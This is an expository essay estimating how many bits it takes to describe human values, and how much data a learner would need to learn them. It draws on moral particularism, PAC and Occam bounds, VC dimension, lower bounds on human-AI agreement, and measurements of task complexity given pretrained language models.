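Tsu is right that this undermines step 4 as stated. But a typical example with a measure of similarity is still a pattern, and so is a set of defaults with conditions that override them. Both are finite and can be used to judge new cases. So moral judgments could have a compact description even if no single feature is shared by all right actions.

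McDowell's more radical reply is that people apply "right" in the same way because they share a form of life, including what they find funny, outrageous or important, and the actions themselves needn't have anything in common. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see this as filial piety, but someone from elsewhere might watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone would call them that.

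Tsu also draws on the philosophical problem of rule-following, which Saul Kripke developed from Wittgenstein's work. A person can apply a word consistently to things that are not alike. "Grue" is a word invented by a philosopher for anything that looks green if examined up to today, or blue if examined later. A real example is "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemistry. So consistent use of "right" doesn't prove that right actions resemble one another.

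McKeever and Ridge argue for generalism from practical wisdom. A practically wise person can tell right from wrong in new circumstances if she has all the relevant information. They argue that she couldn't do this unless there were only a fairly small number of possible reasons and defeaters to check. Schroeder objects that a person can believe in moral knowledge without believing that anybody could judge correctly in every new situation. Schroeder also points out that McKeever and Ridge accept that, on factual questions, anything can be evidence for anything and almost anything can undermine that evidence, yet people still know a lot of facts.

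This comparison answers McKeever and Ridge well, but it doesn't suggest that morality needs a long description. There is no limit to what can count as evidence, yet Yudkowsky holds that factual reasoning has a simple core. If he is right, morality could have a simple core too, even with an endless supply of moral considerations.

### The same positions in bits

None of these philosophers counts bits, so the table translates their views loosely, to give a rough idea of how far apart they could be. The numbers of reasons, modifiers and features are invented. "Modifiers" covers defeaters, enablers and the rest. The totals leave out the bits needed to define terms such as "promise" or "offensive", which could easily make up most of the description in the first two rows.

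| View | Invented example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ross's duties with fixed weights | 7 duties, 8 bits for each weight | 56 |
| Holism, each modifier acts separately | 50 reasons and 20 modifiers, 3 bits for the effect of each modifier on each reason | 3,000 |
| Holism, modifiers interact freely | 50 reasons, 3 bits for the force of each under each of $2^{20}$ combinations of modifiers | 157 million |
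| Strong shapelessness | 100 yes/no features, 1 bit for the verdict on each of $2^{100}$ cases | about $10^{30}$ |

Ross's style of generalism suggests that morality can be described by a short list of duties plus their weights. But the weights have a short description only if they are fixed, and Ross seems to have thought that they vary from case to case without any general rule. The list of duties would then still be short, but the function that assigns the weights could be as long as anything else in the table.

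Holism with a finite number of modifiers gives a finite description, though it may be long. Its length depends much less on the number of modifiers than on whether they interact. If offence always cancels humour, the description needs only one entry for that effect. If the effect depends on the audience, the mood and the speaker in no regular way, the number of entries doubles with each added modifier.

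In terms of description length, strong shapelessness is the claim that no non-moral description of right actions is much shorter than a list of cases. This goes beyond what its defenders say, because they are interested in whether right actions really resemble one another, not whether they have a short description. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a very short description of jade, and "grue" can be defined in one sentence, but neither "jade" nor "grue" picks out things that are alike. Right actions could likewise lack any deep similarity and still have a description of moderate length. Väyrynen also points out that a non-moral pattern too complex for anyone to think or express would still be a pattern, so morality could have a shape even if its description were impossibly long.

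McDowell's view concerns descriptions in non-moral terms. It is compatible with a short description for a reader who already shares our form of life, just as the Chinese observer needs only the words "filial piety". The description length of human values, K(V), could be enormous even if their description length given that form of life, K(V | form of life), is small.

Holton's thesis is harder to translate into a claim about description length. Even if no finite set of principles is enough, a short program might still return all the true verdicts, because it can generate infinitely many principles. The standard axioms of arithmetic, for example, are infinite in number, but a single template produces all except a handful. Gödel proved that any axioms a program can generate, even infinitely many, miss some truths of arithmetic. Ethics would have to be like arithmetic in this respect to be beyond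 every program. Holton draws the parallel with Gödel, but the supersession argument, even if it succeeds, only rules out finite sets of principles.

A person's moral judgments have a finite description whether particularism or generalism is right, because a finite brain produces them. A system trained to predict human judgments therefore has a finite target. Particularism about moral truth could still be correct, because people make moral mistakes, and in sufficiently strange circumstances perhaps everybody would. Moral truth could therefore be more complicated than any brain.

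Supervenience also guarantees a kind of description, even without principles. It implies that a function maps complete non-moral descriptions of situations to verdicts. If the number of possible situations is finite, someone could in theory write this function out as a lookup table with a row for each one. The table counts as a description of V, because a short program could look up any situation in it and return the verdict. But the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that both sides in the debate refuse to call it a principle. It would be full of irrelevant detail, it would amount to an enormous string of "or"s, and it wouldn't explain why anything was right or wrong. The table is also no use for learning, since the filled-in rows give no information about the blank ones.

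The learnability argument succeeds against the lookup table. People judge cases they have never met, and they don't do it at random, so whatever produces their judgments must be far shorter than a list of all possible cases. This shows that the judgments follow a pattern, but it leaves the pattern's length almost entirely open. With 100 features, the list takes $10^{30}$ bits, and even the largest estimate for everything stored in a brain, $10^{15}$ bits, is a thousand trillion times shorter.

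### How people predict values they have never seen

People seem to need only a few examples, and de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes an explanation in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to show this by running away from one. An AI that inferred his values only from his behaviour would therefore have no data about this preference. He calls this the *value generalisation problem*. Statistics from other people sometimes help, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but they are less reliable for very personal situations and don't exist for events that have never happened. The problem grows as an AI becomes more powerful, because it has to correctly evaluate a wider range of outcomes that it could bring about.

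His solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight either, because the cousin presumably values health and a scorpion would threaten it. In another example, Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she doesn't want flu and believes that the vaccine helps. An observer who knows those two things can predict that she will want the vaccine. An observer can also work backwards, inferring from her vaccination that she doesn't want flu.

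De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it. Being vaccinated is therefore worth 6 to her, although she doesn't value it at all for its own sake.

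If most values work like this, a description of them needs only the value of r for each basic outcome, plus the person's beliefs about what leads to what. Those beliefs take many bits to write down, but most of them are ordinary facts about scorpions, viruses and so on. A reader who already knew such facts would need only the basic values and a list of the person's unusual beliefs. The description might then be much shorter than the millions of lines Byrnes thought an adult's likes and wants would take.

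De Font-Reaulx goes further and says it is simply false that human values are irreducibly complex. His argument doesn't support this, because people seem to value everything on Frankena's list for its own sake. Deriving the value of vaccines from that of health, and the value of health from that of avoiding pain, can shorten the description of everything else, but it doesn't shorten the list unless the items on it turn out to be instrumental too. De Font-Reaulx expects it to be easy to infer that people don't want unprecedented catastrophes, since these would destroy so much that they care about, and he is probably right. It is less clear that the same method would show that people don't want a future that kept them healthy and safe but lacked something on the list that nobody had thought to mention.

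He also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. For example, someone may value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula gives the value this person actually puts on smoking, which would be different if they had different beliefs.

Deriving values from other values requires some to start from, and moral rules are among those that people have to learn from examples. In experiments that Shaun Nichols, Kumar and colleagues report in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that in the learning examples, somebody caused a certain outcome. Participants then counted other actions with other outcomes as violations when they had the same form, but they didn't count merely failing to prevent an outcome.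 They had inferred an *act-based* rule, which forbids causing an outcome but not letting it happen.

The examples didn't force this conclusion, because a wider rule against both causing and allowing the outcome would fit them equally well. Nichols and colleagues explain the choice with the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how children learn words. If the wider rule were the real one, a random selection of violations would probably include some cases of allowing, and it would be a coincidence if none turned up. Suppose that a rule h has |h| possible violations, each equally likely to appear as an example. The probability of n particular examples is then

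$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

If the wider rule has twice as many possible violations as the narrow one, each example doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule, so five examples multiply the odds by 32. In terms of code length, the narrow rule saves one bit per example.

The two-part code for verdicts has no such saving, because it takes the examples as given and encodes only their verdicts. The size principle could solve the problem of the missing clause about consciousness only if the examples were a random sample of everything the rule covers. A learner who saw only good lives with somebody conscious in them would then have reason to prefer the narrower rule. But examples of good lives come from human experience, which would contain conscious people whether or not the rule required them.

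Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that participants inferred a rule was act-based after seeing a single violation. On the numbers above, one example shifts the odds only to 2 to 1, so the participants must have expected act-based rules before they saw it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this bias as an *overhypothesis*, a generalisation about what rules are like, though it could also be innate. Most of the rules people learn while growing up are act-based, so they expect the next one to be too. This would let a learner learn a fact about rules in general once, then use it to learn each new rule from very little data.

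A particularist could accept all of these results. The participants knew there was a rule to find, so the experiments are evidence about how people learn rules, not about whether morality consists of them.

In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the statistical account to a principle of liberty, the principle that people may do whatever no rule forbids. It works rather like Holton's "That's it", except that it applies to everything a person has learned so far. A child who knows a dozen prohibitions and accepts the principle has a verdict on every possible action, and needs no examples of permitted ones. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, because the child will assume that any harmful act nobody has mentioned is allowed.

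## How description length bears on the amount of data needed

The participants in Ayars and Nichols's experiments needed only one example because they already expected a certain kind of rule. For a learner who has no such expectations and treats every rule of up to L bits as possible, a standard formula gives a number of examples that is always enough. This number grows in proportion to L.

### How many examples are enough

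The formula belongs to a model of learning that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues extended the model in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989). The learner sees m cases, drawn independently from some fixed probability distribution, with their correct yes/no verdicts. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a new case from the same distribution. The learner should achieve an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, rather than with certainty, because an unlucky sample could mislead any learner.

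Now take one bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error above ε. It agrees with a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m examples with probability less than $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. At most $2^L$ hypotheses have descriptions of L bits or fewer, provided that no description is the beginning of another. The probability that any bad one fits all the examples is therefore below $2^L e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is at most δ once

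$$m \ge \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

With that many examples, any hypothesis of at most L bits that fits them all probably has an error below ε. This is the *Occam bound*, named after Occam's razor.

For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95% (ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05), each bit of description adds 69 examples. A description of 1,000 bytes, Yudkowsky's figure, would take about 555,000 examples. One as long as the human genome would take about $4.3 \times 10^{11}$, or 54 verdicts from everyone alive. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% adds only about 1,100 examples, whereas reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples by ten.

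*Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter by Kearns and Vazirani, shows that a learner's rule only has to be short compared with the data. It doesn't have to be the shortest rule that fits, which is often computationally hard to find. The chapter's example is a rule that requires several conditions at once. Suppose that five conditions matter out of a million features that might. Naming the five takes about 105 bits, but there are far too many combinations to try them all. A fast method first discards every condition that some positive example violates. It then repeatedly picks the remaining condition that excludes the most negative examples not yet excluded, until nearly all of them are. For an error of 1%, it may end up with about 27 conditions instead of five. This longer rule requires more data for the guarantee to hold, but a computer can find it quickly.

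*Sharpening Occam's Razor*, by Li, Tromp and Vitányi, proves a partial converse, that learning implies compression for many kinds of rules. Suppose the sender and receiver of a two-part code have the same learning algorithm. The sender transmits the few examples the algorithm needs and then the cases it still gets wrong, and the receiver runs the algorithm to recover all the verdicts. So if children learn their community's morality from a few thousand corrections, the community's verdicts have a fairly short description for a receiver that already has a child's learning algorithm.

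### When the labels contain mistakes

People make mistakes when they label examples, so perhaps no short rule fits all of the labels. The learner can then choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest. Its error is probably within ε of the best available rule's once

$$m \ge \frac{2\,(L \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta))}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For 1,000 bytes and the same ε and δ, this comes to 111 million examples, 200 times as many as before. The number of examples scales as $1/\epsilon^2$ because the learner may have to tell a rule that disagrees with 25% of labels from one that disagrees with 26%, which is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) presents the general theorem, which has the same scaling.

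That formula allows for any pattern of mistakes. If a perfect rule is among the candidates, and each label is wrong with the same probability η regardless of the case, far fewer examples are enough. A bad rule can then look as good as the true one only by matching the labels at least as often on the cases where the two differ, and there the labels favour the true rule. The number of examples becomes

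$$m \ge \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\,\bigl(1 - 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\bigr)}.$$

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, 1,000 bytes take about 4.1 million examples.

Neither formula accounts for systematic mistakes in the labels. If labellers consistently approve of flattering answers, the rule that best fits their labels also gives flattery high scores, and more labels of the same kind only make the learner more confident in that rule.

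### How many answers a learner must have

These formulas give upper bounds on the amount of data needed. That much data is enough even for the hardest distribution of cases, but a learner may need far less. Showing that long descriptions make values hard to learn would require a lower bound.

Counting possible answers gives the simplest lower bound on the data needed. A set of m yes/no answers can take only $2^m$ forms, so it can distinguish at most $2^m$ value systems. Identifying one of $2^L$ equally likely value systems therefore takes at least L answers, however the learner chooses its questions. If L is 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), the learner needs at least 8,000 answers.

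Mistakes raise the number. If each answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At p = 0.75 this is about 0.19 bits, so reliably identifying an 8,000-bit value system takes at least about 42,000 answers. At ten seconds an answer, one person could give them in three working weeks. The 4.1 million examples that are certainly enough for a 1% error would take the same person nearly six years of full-time work.

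| Description | Bits | Answers needed to identify it | Needed if 75% are right | Random examples enough for 1% error | Enough if 75% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's differences from another (100 bytes) | 800 | 800 | 4,200 | 56,000 | 416,000 |
| Yudkowsky's placeholder (1,000 bytes) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 42,000 | 555,000 | 4.1 million |
| Strongly constrained DNA (25 MB) | $2 \times 10^8$ | $2 \times 10^8$ | $1.1 \times 10^9$ | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{11}$ |
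| Whole genome (775 MB) | $6.2 \times 10^9$ | $6.2 \times 10^9$ | $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

The "needed" columns assume that the learner must identify the value system exactly and starts with no idea which one is right. A learner that already finds some value systems much more plausible than others needs fewer answers, and the relevant measure is closer to the conditional description length. A learner that can tolerate a few errors also needs fewer answers, because it doesn't have to distinguish value systems that nearly always agree. People can also give more than one bit at a time. For example, ranking ten options can convey almost 22 bits, because there are about 3.6 million possible orders.

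### VC dimension

A lower bound on the data needed for approximate learning depends on how flexible the learner's set of hypotheses is. A set of hypotheses *shatters* a group of cases if every possible pattern of yes and no on those cases is produced by some hypothesis in the set. The *VC dimension* of the set, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest group that it shatters. For example, hypotheses of the form "yes if the number lies between a and b" can produce all four patterns on two numbers. None of them gives yes for the lowest and highest of three numbers and no for the middle one, so the VC dimension of this set is 2.

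Shattering matters because a learner cannot infer the verdicts on some of the shattered cases from the verdicts on the others. If the dimension is d and all d shattered cases are equally common, a learner that has seen half of them must guess the other half. For at least one possible target, it will get at least a quarter of all cases wrong on average.

Li and colleagues set out the standard bounds. The number of examples that a learner needs in the worst case is more than the first expression below, and the second is always enough:

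$$\max\left(\frac{d-1}{32\epsilon},\ \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4}{\epsilon}\left(d\log_2\frac{12}{\epsilon} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

Labeling d cases in every possible way takes $2^d$ hypotheses, so a set of $2^L$ hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most L. If the set of rules up to 8,000 bits long had a VC dimension of 8,000, a learner would need about 25,000 examples in the worst case to reach 1% error with 99% confidence.

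The term $(1/\epsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ doesn't depend on d. If two rules differ only on a kind of case that comes up about 1% of the time, a learner can't tell which rule is right until it sees such a case, and it needs about 460 random examples to be 99% sure of seeing one. The missing clause about consciousness is the extreme version, in which the deciding case never comes up. A learner that can choose which cases to ask about doesn't have to wait, provided it asks about a case that distinguishes the rules.

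The VC dimension can be far below the description length. One example is the class of rules that give a weight to each of 1,000 yes/no considerations and approve an action if the total is high enough, much as Ross's duties would work if their weights were fixed. Blumer and colleagues cite a result that puts the number of different rules of this kind between $2^{499,500}$ and $2^{1,000,000}$, so a typical one takes at least about 500,000 bits to write down. The VC dimension of the class is at most 1,001. For an error of 1%, counting the rules gives a bound of up to 69 million examples, while the VC bound is about 4 million. Many of the rules differ only on a few unusual combinations of considerations, so the learner has little need to tell them apart.

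### Long but easy, short but hard

VC dimension is a property of a set of hypotheses, so it isn't informative about a single value function. Nor does a single value function require any particular amount of data. If a learner knew that human values were one of two candidates, each a billion bits long, the answer to one question on which they disagreed would show which was right. The Occam bound contains L only because L limits how many hypotheses there are. Sterkenburg quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that an arbitrary set with the same number of hypotheses would give identical results. The guarantee also holds only relative to the set, so if the set leaves out human values and everything close to them, the learner quickly settles on the best of the wrong hypotheses.

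Even a rule with no finite description can be easy to learn. Suppose that people with incomes above some threshold ought to give to charity, and that the threshold is a real number picked at random. Its digits never end and follow no pattern, so no finite program gives the exact rule. A learner can still guess that the threshold is the lowest income it has seen labelled "ought to give". It will then be wrong only about incomes between the true threshold and its guess, and 300 examples are enough for 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of incomes fall in that range. Blumer and colleagues give a similar example with four thresholds. A man counts as being of medium build if his height and weight both fall within certain ranges, and the learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. About 1,750 examples are enough for the same accuracy.

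These threshold rules show that exact description length can badly overstate the data needed to learn a rule. They are easy to learn because their first few digits settle nearly every case, so a short description approximates them well. If human values required 8,000 bits even for a rough approximation, the threshold example would give little reason to think they could be learned from less data than their description length implies.

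A short rule can also be hard to learn because finding it takes too much computation, even when the data determine it. A *pseudorandom function* is a short program that uses a secret key to turn each input into a yes or no that looks like a coin toss. With a 128-bit key, someone who knows the rest of the program lacks only 128 bits. Each wrong key agrees with the right one on about half of all inputs, so 133 examples would be enough to eliminate all the wrong keys with 95% probability. The learner would still have to find the right key. Cryptographers generally assume that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If such functions exist, there are pseudorandom functions that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict noticeably better than by guessing, even if it chooses which inputs to see. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows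 no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.

Human values are presumably not like this, because people learn them from one another using brains with limited computing power. But the example shows that even when a short program can compute something, a machine may not be able to learn it from examples.

### Whether values have to be low-dimensional

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* offers a number in support of the opposite inference, from complex values to hopeless learning. It uses a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004 for learning from demonstrations. In their set-up, a learner watches an expert, such as a skilled driver, and assumes that the expert is maximising a weighted sum of k known features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The learner estimates how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces on average, then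 looks for behaviour that produces the same amounts. It is enough to watch

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, where γ sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0.9 the expert looks about 10 steps ahead, and at γ = 0.99 about 100. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 1.2 million | 120 million |
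| k = 1,000 | 210 million | 21 billion |

The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that learning may be feasible only if values have few dimensions.

The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is enough, so it doesn't support the post's claim that at least that many are required. The post's own proposed test shows how big the gap between the sufficient and required numbers might be. For ten dimensions, the post says predictions of people's choices should stop improving much after about 150 comparisons.

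The 20 billion figure also depends on an extremely strict standard of accuracy. In the formula, ε is a shortfall in total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. An ε of 0.1 is therefore 0.1% of the maximum, not the 10% tolerance the post describes. If the learner may fall short by 10% of the maximum, the 21 billion drops to 2.1 million.

Even the factor of k in front of the logarithm is avoidable, because it comes from keeping the combined error over all the features small. Abbeel and Ng assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, so the error in total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. The learner then needs to limit only this largest error, which removes the factor of k. With a 10% tolerance, about 1,200 demonstrations are then enough for ten features and about 2,100 for a thousand.

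Rules that weigh k considerations can have a VC dimension as high as k + 1, which sets a lower bound on the number of labelled examples needed to learn them. For 1,000 considerations and an error of 1%, a learner may need more than 3,100 examples. More considerations therefore require more data, but this bound does not show that learning to weigh a thousand of them is infeasible.

The argument also treats dimension as a measure of complexity, but dimension is quite different from description length. A thousand weights at 8 bits each take only 8,000 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's placeholder, but ten features could take gigabytes to define if one of them were "treats people fairly". Abbeel and Ng's learner is given the definitions. Sterkenburg discusses an extreme case, in which the hypotheses are the sine curves sin(αx) and each hypothesis labels a point "yes" if the curve is positive there.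 These hypotheses have a single adjustable number, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because the digits of α can encode any labels for any number of suitably chosen points. Whether human preferences have few dimensions has to be measured, and if they do, that would make learning easier only for a learner that already had the right features.

### Lower bounds on reaching agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves lower bounds on communication rather than on learning from examples. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in, and they exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores probably differ by at most ε. They are perfectly rational and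 have unlimited computing power. Nayebi reasons that if agreement takes a lot of communication even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines.

The most general result is that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, every possible protocol has to exchange at least on the order of

$$M N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$$

bits. The full proof, in the earlier version *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), uses M non-overlapping copies of one problem, so agreement on one objective is no help with the next. This corresponds to Yudkowsky's intrinsic complexity, on which value consists of many independent facts. The bound doesn't apply if many values follow from a few others, as de Font-Reaulx argues they do.

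Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable", but the formula doesn't imply this for any moderate number of values. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01, it gives about 27,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if M, the number of objectives, is exponentially large, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. But a brain that stores at most $10^{15}$ bits can't hold that many independent values.

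A stronger result adds a term proportional to D, the number of possible states. With 100 yes/no features, D is about $10^{30}$, which would make the requirement impossible to meet in practice. But the result covers only protocols in which the agents first reconcile their beliefs about the states by a particular method, and in which each bit of a message shifts the odds by a limited factor. It is also a worst-case result, so some beliefs and objectives require this much communication, but human ones might not.

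Nayebi's last lower bound applies to agents with limited computing power that learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by only a small amount ν, they may have to draw on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start. This is the same obstacle as waiting for a rare case to come up among random examples. Nayebi advises concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of covering every state evenly. This advice is sensible whatever the description length of human values.

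Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes the much stronger claim that safety rules contain more incompressible information than any feasible neural network can store. Yao supports this only by asserting that laws and taboos are numerous and arbitrary, without estimating the number of bits in the rules or the capacity of a network. Yao also states a theorem that robustly safe policies have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would have no chance of being robustly safe. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to a network can always push its safety margin below the required level. This is false for any network whose margin is well above that level, because the margin changes continuously as the network changes. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

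## How much a language model's prior knowledge shortens the description

The Occam bound treats all rules of up to L bits alike, but a learner that already knows something about people will find some rules far more plausible than others. Let P(h) be the probability that the learner gives to a rule h before it sees any examples. If h fits all m examples, its error is probably below ε once

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

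The proof is nearly the same as before. It limits each bad rule h to a probability of at most δP(h) of fitting all the examples by luck, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. Since a code length of L bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-L}$, a trained language model can supply the probabilities P(h), as long as the examples played no part in its training. The number of examples needed then depends on K(V|θ), the description length of V given the model's weights θ. If 30 bits were enough to specify V given the model, about 2,400 random examples would be enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, even if describing V without the model took gigabytes.

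### Task complexity

Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text (about 24 terabytes for Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters). In post-training, its developers teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, using far less text (about 180 gigabytes for the Olmo3 models). In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means adapting a model to a task, whether or not the task involves values. Zhou and colleagues had found that 1,000 examples could teach a pretrained model to follow instructions well. Critics replied that on many tasks, models keep improving with far more examples.

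Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of their measure of a task's complexity, the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. For a task T, the measure and its conditional form are

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}, \qquad C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program P with access to the weights θ. The hypothesis becomes the claim that many tasks with a high C(T_δ) have a low C(T_δ|θ). The two quantities are related by

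$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le C(T_\delta) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta) + K(\theta) + c,$$

up to small constants. The right-hand side is there because someone without the model could always write its weights into the program. A task can therefore have a very short description given a model and still need gigabytes without it.

As with K, any program that does the job gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build their programs in three ways:

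- **Compressed data.** The program contains training examples, and it trains the model on them before answering any questions. It stores the examples in a code that gives a word log₂(1/p) bits if the model expected that word with probability p. A word that the model thought had a 50% chance takes one bit, and one with a chance of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. With SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, a set of 395,000 worked maths problems takes about 3×10⁷ bits, or 76 bits per problem.
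- **Small adapters.** The program contains a relatively small set of extra numbers, already trained, which it adds to the model's fixed weights.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed text, such as an explanation of the task or a few solved examples, and puts it in front of every question.

The length of a program includes its Python script but not the software libraries it calls, which count as part of the machine. It also excludes the work of finding the program, so an adapter may be short even though training it took hundreds of thousands of examples.

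### What the measurements show

All the models in this table had only been pretrained. The maths questions come from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | maths | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | maths | about 1.2×10⁶ | 78.4% |
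| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo3-7B | maths | 5×10⁶ | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo3-7B | instruction following | 2.5×10⁷ | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 | maths | 5×10¹⁰ | 58.4%, its best |

Without any help, the pretrained models get between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths questions right, so 4,358 bits make a large difference to Olmo3-32B. Most of those bits may not be about maths, because most of the shortest programs are prompts, and the Python script for a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program is one of these, only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes, are left for the compressed prompt. The same subtraction leaves 36 bytes for French translation.

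Gaining the last few points of accuracy, from 72.2% to 78.4%, requires a program about 275 times as long, and much longer programs hardly improve on that. If human values are similar, a few bytes might be enough for a model to match most human verdicts, while matching the rest might take megabytes.

Some of these upper bounds are probably very loose. The program that gets SmolLM3's best score is 5×10¹⁰ bits long, about the size of all the model's parameters at 16 bits each, so it seems to contain a complete new set of weights. But those weights came from training on the maths problems, which compress to about 3×10⁷ bits. A program that stored the problems and repeated the training should get the same score and be less than a thousandth as long.

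After post-training, lengthening the program beyond 10⁴ bits hardly changes the score. SmolLM3's best maths score also rises to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call this a collapse in complexity. The tasks are no simpler, but post-training has put information into θ that the program would otherwise have to contain. Some of that information came from direct practice, because the post-training data for both models included material for the maths and instruction-following tests.

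It isn't clear how far these results apply to values. A maths problem has one right answer, and a simple program can check the rules in the instruction-following test, such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas". For moral judgments, somebody would first have to choose a scoring function, and the obvious choice, agreement with a group of people, measures what those people say. We also can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task by subtracting C(T_δ|θ) from C(T_δ), because there is no good estimate of C(T_δ), the program length needed without a model. There is no good estimate of the length of human values either.

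### Different readers and different targets

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much shorter adaptation. The method changes a model's weights only along fixed, mostly random combinations of directions. It trains the strength of each combination and uses the same few strengths throughout the network. Training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raises Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. The 26 bytes don't include the code that sets up the combinations.

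They get this result only with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and learns whether its final answers were right. When they train it to imitate worked solutions instead, 13 numbers bring it to only 83%, and matching reinforcement learning takes updates 100 to 1,000 times as large. Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its wording, and the model cannot tell these from the details that do. A reward carries at most one bit of information, but that bit is relevant because it indicates whether the final answer was right.

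The model probably doesn't learn much mathematics from the 26 bytes. In a second set of results, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, so part of the 15-point gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Finding the 13 numbers, 208 bits in all, took up to 90,000 bits of reward, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass.

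In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how far they could compress an adapter while keeping 90% of the improvement it gave. For the same maths data, they needed 0.41 bits per number in the adapter with Qwen2.5-7B, but 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics. The model can also change which data set needs the fewest bits. Of three data sets, one on tagging financial reports took the fewest for six of the seven models, but for Qwen2.5-7B the maths data took fewer. So the description length of a data set "given a language model" depends on which model is used.

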